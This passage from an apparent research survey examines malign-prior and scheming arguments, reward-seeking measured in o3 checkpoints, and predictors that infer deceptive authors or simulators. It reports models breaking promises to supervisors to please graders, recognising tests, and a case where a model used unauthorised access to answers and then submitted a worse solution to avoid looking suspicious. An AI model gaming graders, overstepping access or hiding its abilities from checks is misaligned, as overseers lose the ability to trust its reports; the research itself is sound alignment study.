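They also disagreed about which agents are easiest to specify. The critic imagined two agents that use the same planner to pursue different goals. The difference in their description lengths is then approximately

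K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive),

where U is the formula for what the agent values. Almost any goal will do for the deceptive agent, which behaves well during training for strategic reasons, so its formula can be very short. The aligned agent's formula has to describe what people want, which may take many more bits. The defender answered that the goal in this proposal, to predict accurately or defer, is not complicated.

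That answer seems right for a system that only predicts, but weaker for one that has to act on human values. Either way, the formula compares the prior probabilities of finished agents. Gradient descent instead modifies an existing network, so a goal with a short description may still be hard to reach from the network's current parameters.

### Counting possible networks

A dispute in 2024 concerned arguments that count the possible results of training. In outline, the premise is that a wide range of goals would lead an agent to behave well during training in order to pursue those goals later, while only a narrow range would lead it to behave well for the right reasons. The conclusion is that training is more likely to produce a schemer, meaning an agent of the first kind.

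A sceptic replied that deep learning adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time. Because it does not search over Turing machines or circuits of varying size, the sceptic considered results about Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors irrelevant. An opponent answered that the analysis is trivial to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size, and that the main criticism did not depend on Solomonoff induction.

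Fixing the size makes little difference by itself, since cut-off induction also favours simple programs. But the result of a counting argument depends heavily on what one counts. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, more than half of the possible lists of test answers contain between 47 and 53 errors out of 100. Someone who counted every list equally would expect trained networks to do no better than guessing, but their error rate was about 2%. Weighting each list by the volume of weight settings that produce it gives almost the right answer. Nobody has measured these volumes for networks with different goals, so the figures required for the counting argument about schemers are not available.

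The two sides agreed that networks probably do not share Solomonoff's prior. The sceptic said they would be shocked if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The opponent said that essentially all hope for networks' inductive biases came from their being unlike a true simplicity prior.

### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence about agents in real networks comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever a grader scores highly. These agents arise because pursuing goals helps with the tasks. Unlike the agents in the malign prior argument, they are not simulated civilisations and do not need any views about other universes.

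According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favours patterns of thought to the extent that they lead to behaviour that gets them selected, but the result also depends on an implicit prior over those patterns. This resembles Bayesian updating, with reward in place of predictive accuracy.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a quantitative version, using an equation from population genetics. The developers measured how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how far its rewards exceeded those of the alternatives. They fitted one constant to a single training run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between the predicted and actual gains was 0.79. With the same constant, they could also predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different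 reward functions.

In the simplest equation of this type, the log-odds of a behaviour rise with each batch by an amount proportional to its advantage. If they rise by 0.01 per batch, a behaviour that starts at one response in a thousand reaches half of all responses after about 690 batches, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 1,380. A low starting probability therefore does not delay a rewarded behaviour by much, if it occurs at all. A behaviour with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ would occur about once in a trillion responses, so training would probably never reinforce it directly. Exact Bayesian updating has no such threshold and can raise the probability of any hypothesis with a nonzero prior.

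A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary theory, which relates changes in a trait to its correlation with success. In a simple simulated policy, the reward depended on each action's hidden quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between a trait and that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation predicted. The researchers also applied the equation to small language models.

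Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They hope that identifying the pressures behind misaligned traits will let developers address the cause.

Variety in the training tasks may push a network toward reasoning about how to get reward. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training makes a network more likely to reason this way, as opposed to learning habits that happen to earn reward. With enough variety, such reasoning can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

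General reasoning about reward could spread through ordinary training on many tasks, even if the network's prior strongly favoured simpler habits. Suppose, as an invented example, that a useful habit initially appears in one response in a hundred and reasoning about reward in one in a million, and that each gains 0.02 in log-odds for every batch in which it helps. After 1,000 batches on one kind of task, the habit is still 10,000 times as common as the reasoning. If the same 1,000 batches are instead divided equally among ten kinds of task, each needing its own habit, then each habit gains from only 100 batches, while the reasoning gains from all 1,000 if it carries over fully between tasks. The reasoning ends up about 6,600 times as common as the habit on each task.

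### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. A model that seeks reward and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore made the models believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

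The researchers used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of a checkpoint on synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model might treat claims in a prompt as false or as part of a test.

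Both copies then faced coding tasks on which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and completing the work. With a late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Each figure comes from about 300 trials.

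Some of the tests involved harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favoured the grader's preference over that of users or developers more than earlier checkpoints did. When the documents contrasted two authorities that were not graders, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to whatever the documents described. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

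The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt found no sign of the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 and o3 may have been trained differently in many ways, so the result is better evidence that reward-seeking is not inevitable than that the o3 finding was wrong.

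### Recognising checks, and reasons to exploit their absence

Christiano's argument requires a reasoner that can recognise unchecked decisions. On the targeted evaluations, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final actions at the grader in 39–42%. Some models also recognised that the experiment was artificial. One model sided with the users because it expected the real graders to reward that, and OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the conflict between users and grader as a test.

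Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

In these cases, the models were estimating whether anyone would check their work and what a checker would look for. They could do this using general knowledge and the material they were given, without simulating their surroundings as Christiano's agents do. Such estimates can be wrong. A model that suspects tests everywhere may behave well even on decisions that nobody checks, and if a model fails to recognize a test, its developers have a chance to catch it misbehaving.

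The reasoner also needs a motive to influence those decisions, and the experiments do not establish one. A reward-seeker might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. An agent that seeks approval to gain influence later is much like Christiano's agents, except that its goals come from training. An agent that values approval for its own sake has no particular reason to deceive anyone when it believes no grader is present, though nothing then makes it act as its developers want. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both kinds, because both follow the grader's preferences under oversight. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know what the model does when it is convinced that no grader will ever see the result.

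## Sequence models that infer their situation from context

A language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, but its predictions change with every word. A recipe and a court judgment continue differently, so a good predictor has to infer the kind of text from the earlier words. In doing this, a trained model can behave like a Bayesian learner, with the text so far as its data and the possible sources of that text as its hypotheses. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) distinguishes the hypothesis that gradient descent approximates Solomonoff induction during training from the hypothesis that trained transformers approximate it when they process a prompt.

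### A prior learned from data

Suppose a developer trains a model on sequences of coin flips. A fair coin produced 99% of the sequences, and a two-headed coin produced the other 1%. Among the sequences that open with ten heads, about 91% come from the two-headed coin, because a fair coin rarely starts that way. Log loss is lowest when predictions match the real frequencies, so the best prediction after ten heads is another head with a probability of about 95.6%. Before the first flip it is 50.5%. A model that predicts this way behaves as if it gave the two-headed coin a probability of 1% at the start and then applied Bayes' rule. In general, the ideal prediction is

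P(next symbol | text so far) = Σₛ P(s | text so far) · P(next symbol | text so far, s),

where s ranges over the possible sources.

The model's working prior is the set of probabilities it in effect gives to the sources before the text begins. In this example, the 1% comes from the make-up of the training data. The volume of weight space that a solution fills affects whether training finds a good predictor, but it does not set the 1%.

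The worry about malign priors can therefore return even if the network posterior is harmless. Suppose training finds exactly the weights the developer hoped for, which predict text accurately and contain no goals. If some of the training text is deliberately deceptive, an accurate predictor assigns some probability to a deceptive author having written the prompt, and it predicts deceptive text when the prompt looks like such an author's work. Conjecture, an AI safety company, describes this kind of training as aiming for Bayes-optimal inference over the prior of the training distribution. It also says that GPT models do not seem to be agents overall, but that a suitable prompt can make them behave in goal-directed ways.

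Training does not discourage this, because a model lowers its loss when it correctly predicts a liar's next sentence. Christiano's agents, by contrast, lose probability weight when someone observes them making a false prediction.

### Networks trained on random programs

If random programs generate the training sequences, the ideal working prior is a version of the universal prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks could learn this prior. They wrote BrainPhoque, a programming language with seven instructions, in which every program is valid. Each random program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

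The researchers compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, which learn what to keep in memory, and networks with an added stack or tape. They trained each kind in three sizes on 64 million sequences. They also used two simpler kinds of data. In one, a varying number of earlier bits determined the probabilities for the next bit. The other consisted of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

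| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that depend on earlier bits | The exact Bayesian predictor | The largest transformer and LSTM matched it |
| Algorithmic tasks | The correct answers | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | A loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction | All the models beat it, and larger ones generally did better |

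The first result is the strongest evidence that the networks had learned Bayesian inference, because the right answer is known. Nobody can compute the right answer for random programs, so the researchers could only calculate a limit from the length of the program that generated each sequence. The models did worse on sequences with longer programs, as Solomonoff induction would. Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better on the algorithmic tasks, which they had never seen.

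The transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes this to how they encoded each symbol's position. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to Solomonoff induction, but only with unlimited data, program limits that grow without bound, a network able to represent the answer, and training that finds it.

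"Learning Universal Predictors" also proves that, under mild conditions, sampling programs from any computable distribution that gives every program some probability produces the same prior as fair coin flips on a different universal machine. This let the researchers sample interesting programs 137 times as often. For Christiano's argument, it means that whoever chooses the training data in effect chooses the machine, and a different machine can enormously change the odds between two hypotheses.

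None of these programs could contain a civilisation in only 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells. The experiment shows that a network can learn a working prior over short programs, but it has no bearing on whether that prior would include agents.

Later researchers have mostly used such data to prepare models for other tasks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) repeatedly passes random data through random computations and proves that the result approaches the universal distribution. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes the programs that a learner trains on. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trains language models on grid worlds loosely like the Game of Life, which improved their later performance on text by up to 6% on a standard measure. The model in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains on no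 real text and has to infer what it can about a language from the prompt. A working prior learned from abstract patterns can therefore help with language, but this does not show what working prior ordinary language models have.

### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that ordinary language models already come close to Solomonoff's prior. They turn a model into a set of programs that print a text x. Each program uses the model's weights, a compressed version of x, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for continuing the text. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed version. Wan and Mei then treat the fixed weights as part of the universal machine, so the weights no longer count towards a program's length. The programs'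 prior probabilities add up to M̄(x), which cannot exceed the universal prior M(x) on that machine. M̄(x) rises as the training loss falls.

A second theorem shows that, for long texts, the probabilities derived from M̄ are the model's own next-word probabilities, all multiplied by the same factor. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes this factor.

The weak point is the step from M̄ to M, because a quantity that rises towards a limit may stay far below it. The same construction works for any computable predictor, even one that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and it would return that predictor's own forecasts. For a model the size of Kimi K3, moving the weights into the machine also hides about 45 trillion bits there, while the disputes about Christiano's agents concern tens or hundreds of bits. Wan and Mei's experiments test a different consequence of their theory. They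 found that examples were more useful in a prompt when the model was less confident on them, which other theories could also explain.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that next-word training only fits the probabilities in the data, and does not by itself weight hypotheses by program length. They report a test of 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits. One simple rule predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. By the same reasoning as in the error bound for Solomonoff induction, a mixture that gives this rule a prior weight of 10% can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, three models settled at 7 to 13 bits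 behind, as would be expected from a mixture that gave the rule a prior weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000, while others kept falling further behind.

The 10% is a choice, and a model trained on human writing can reasonably be expected to predict that a run of digits will end, so these models may still be roughly Bayesian with a different prior. But the test is evidence against the specific claim that they share Solomonoff's prior. Zenil and colleagues' general point also fits the coin example, where the two-headed coin gets 1% whatever the length of its description. Christiano's agents depend on their world having a short description, which doesn't make that world more probable under a working prior that follows the data.

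Simplicity may still matter where the training data are thin, because a network's bias toward simple functions affects how it extrapolates to prompts unlike any in its training set. Approximation errors also matter more there. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* bounds the extra error when some sources are up to C times as common in use as in training. If the predictor is within η bits of the ideal one on the training mixture, the bound is proportional to log C + C·η. With η = 0.01, this sum is about 20 when C is a thousand and about 10,000 when C is a million.

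### Reading a model's prior from its output

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, July 2026) applies a method for measuring a working prior directly. A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained on sequences generated by drawing a hidden task from a prior and then drawing observations that depend on the task. The researchers let the model generate a long continuation, treat the result as real data, and calculate which task it indicates. They repeat this many times, and the distribution of answers approximates the model's prior if the prompt is empty, or its posterior if the prompt contains data.

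For example, they trained a transformer on flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. With an empty prompt, the continuations implied biases spread evenly over that range. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the implied biases clustered around 18%, closely matching the exact Bayesian answer.

A long sample can reveal more about a model's uncertainty than a single prediction. A model that assigns all its probability to a coin being fair predicts heads with a probability of 50%, and so does a model that assigns equal probability to the coin having two heads or two tails. If each generates 100 flips, the first produces a mix of heads and tails, and the second produces 100 identical results. Similarly, assigning a 1% probability to a deceptive author having written the prompt would barely change a model's averaged prediction, but about one in a hundred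 of its continuations should read like that author's work.

Aswadi and colleagues tested the method on drawing coloured balls from urns, linear regression, and sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. When training used only four or eight different tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated on those tasks. With more tasks, the models moved towards the general distribution the researchers had drawn the tasks from, even though a prior limited to the training tasks would have given a lower loss. A network's working prior can therefore differ from the one its data would justify, presumably because of its architecture and training method.

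The method's results are hardest to interpret on prompts unlike the training data, where a malign hypothesis would matter most. In the regression experiment, one such prompt produced a posterior that matched neither of the two the researchers had calculated. Either the model was reasoning in some other way, or the method's assumptions had failed. The method assumes, at least approximately, that the order of the observations does not matter, or that only the transitions between neighbouring symbols do. Ordinary text meets neither condition, and nobody knows whether the method works on language models. Aswadi and colleagues suggest training a small transformer on a mixture of personas and tracking its posterior over them as it processes adversarial examples, which would make it possible to study malign sources under controlled conditions.

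### Predicting a deceptive author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what would happen if someone used a very capable text predictor to do research. The user writes the opening of a document that a brilliant researcher might have produced, and the model predicts the rest. The danger is that the model may infer that an AI wrote the document instead. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. As AI systems improve, they likewise become the most likely source of exceptional research.

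Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a deceptive AI system wrote a given document. Such a system would publish an apparent solution to a famous problem in one document out of a hundred, and people would do so in one out of a million. Given a prompt that announces a solution, the author is equally likely to be the AI system or a person. The model would then predict deceptive text half the time, although it has no goal of deceiving anyone. Its prediction of what a superintelligent author would write could be wrong in the details and might still be harmful.

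This kind of inference depends on ordinary facts about who writes what, so the user can influence it. Hubinger and colleagues propose prompts that make the model more likely to infer a human author, such as ones that set the document in a time before powerful AI. They also propose labeling each training text with its real date and web address. These measures become less effective as the user asks for more impressive work, because a human author becomes less plausible.

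There is some anecdotal evidence that models infer who wrote a text. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to continue an article headed "The future of AI". The model ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author straight after the heading, it gave a person's name, which suggests that its own text had changed its prediction of the author. Another version wrote a vague essay under a heading that promised a full solution to AI alignment, but attempted a solution when the heading also named a research organisation. OpenAI had fine-tuned these models, which may have made them more likely to mention AI, and the researchers could not later reproduce the first result. None of the examples involved a deceptive author.

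Developers now follow next-word training with a good deal of reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model still behaves as a predictor after that. If it does not, its own learned goals matter more than its guesses about who wrote the text.

### Predictors that conclude they are in a simulation

The more exotic possibility is that a model attributes its input to someone who is simulating the world in order to influence predictions. In a 2022 post that *Malign Prior Arguments* lists, Cleo Nardo argued that language models might reach this conclusion without simulating anyone. In Nardo's example, Alice asks a language model whether a mysterious box with a red button makes ice cream. Pressing the button would actually release hostile creatures. The model might estimate how likely the box is to make ice cream, or it might have learned to predict the answer of an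 ideal predictor that considers every possible world. If Christiano is right, simulated creatures who want to get out have distorted the ideal predictor's answer, and a model that can follow Christiano's reasoning would reproduce the distortion.

As in Kosoy's version of the argument, the model only needs to reason about simulators in general terms, which takes little computation. Nardo considers both ways of generalising from the training data to be equally valid. But the second adds a layer of modelling that does not improve any training prediction, so a preference for simple solutions should count against it, though nobody has measured how strongly.

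Hubinger and colleagues describe the same danger in terms of the model's "camera", the process that turns the state of the world into the model's data. For a language model, this process includes people writing text, websites publishing it, and a developer collecting and filtering it. A model could define its camera in fixed, physical terms, such as whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. It would then never predict what a simulated camera would show. Alternatively, it could treat the camera as unknown and consider every process that might have produced its data, as Solomonoff induction does. Those processes would include simulations, and the model might predict that the people running the simulation are about to change the world.

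The difference also matters for odder attacks within our own universe. One reader of this debate asked how writing a wrong answer 10¹⁰⁰ times, in the future or in another timeline, could make it more probable. It could if the model treated each copy as a possible source of its prompt, since the copies would outnumber the genuine source. The copies would have no effect on a model whose camera stops at 2022.

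It is uncertain which kind of camera a model would learn. Hubinger and colleagues think the general camera is probably the simplest, because the model can infer its data source instead of storing a description of it. But tracking the possibility of a simulation does not help with the training task, so a model might never represent it unless its search for explanations were very general. A language model's training text also describes language models, the companies that build them and the data they use, which makes a physical camera easier to learn. Developers might make it easier still by simplifying how they collect data.

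Careful prompts would not solve this problem, because any evidence a user supplies could also appear in a simulation. An unlikely prompt could even make the problem worse. If the prompt reports a lucky result from a random number generator, the model may treat this as evidence of a simulation, since such luck would be common in simulations that someone has arranged. In a separate discussion, one person suggested that an AI system could ignore simulation hypotheses, but accepted the reply that this would first require defining which hypotheses count as simulations, which is hard to do formally.

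Nobody has reported a trained model whose predictions changed because it inferred that beings in another universe were simulating it. The closest evidence is that some models recognise tests as artificial, but they attribute the tests to their own developers. Real training text contains no sudden interventions by simulators, so the only simulation hypotheses consistent with it are those that place the intervention after training or in situations the training data do not cover.

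### The four requirements for a working prior

Language models easily meet the requirement that the learner can represent a goal-directed reasoner, because much of their training text was written by people with goals. The model only needs to be able to imitate such a reasoner when the prompt calls for it, not to contain a permanent agent. It may do a poor job of imitating a reasoner more capable than itself.

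Whether deceptive authors get enough weight depends on how common they are in the data and how well the prompt fits them, and developers can change both. For simulators, it depends on how the model represents its camera, and nobody has estimated their weight. In either case, a false prediction has a less lasting effect on a malign source than in Solomonoff induction, where it permanently reduces the weight of the hypothesis behind it. A language model with fixed parameters starts every new conversation from the same working prior, so the source regains its original weight unless developers retrain the model or put the correction in the prompt.

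A predictor that imitates a deceiver also has to recognise which decisions go unchecked about as well as the deceiver would. It can learn some of this from its training data, since fraudulent advertisements and invented testimonials show what readers tend not to verify. Simulators would need to intervene after particular decisions, and a model could only guess which ones they would choose.

The motive can lie entirely outside the network, either with an author who wants to mislead the reader or with a simulator who wants to influence our universe. The model may aim only to predict accurately, like the oracle Matolcsi describes, so training away its own goals would not remove the danger.
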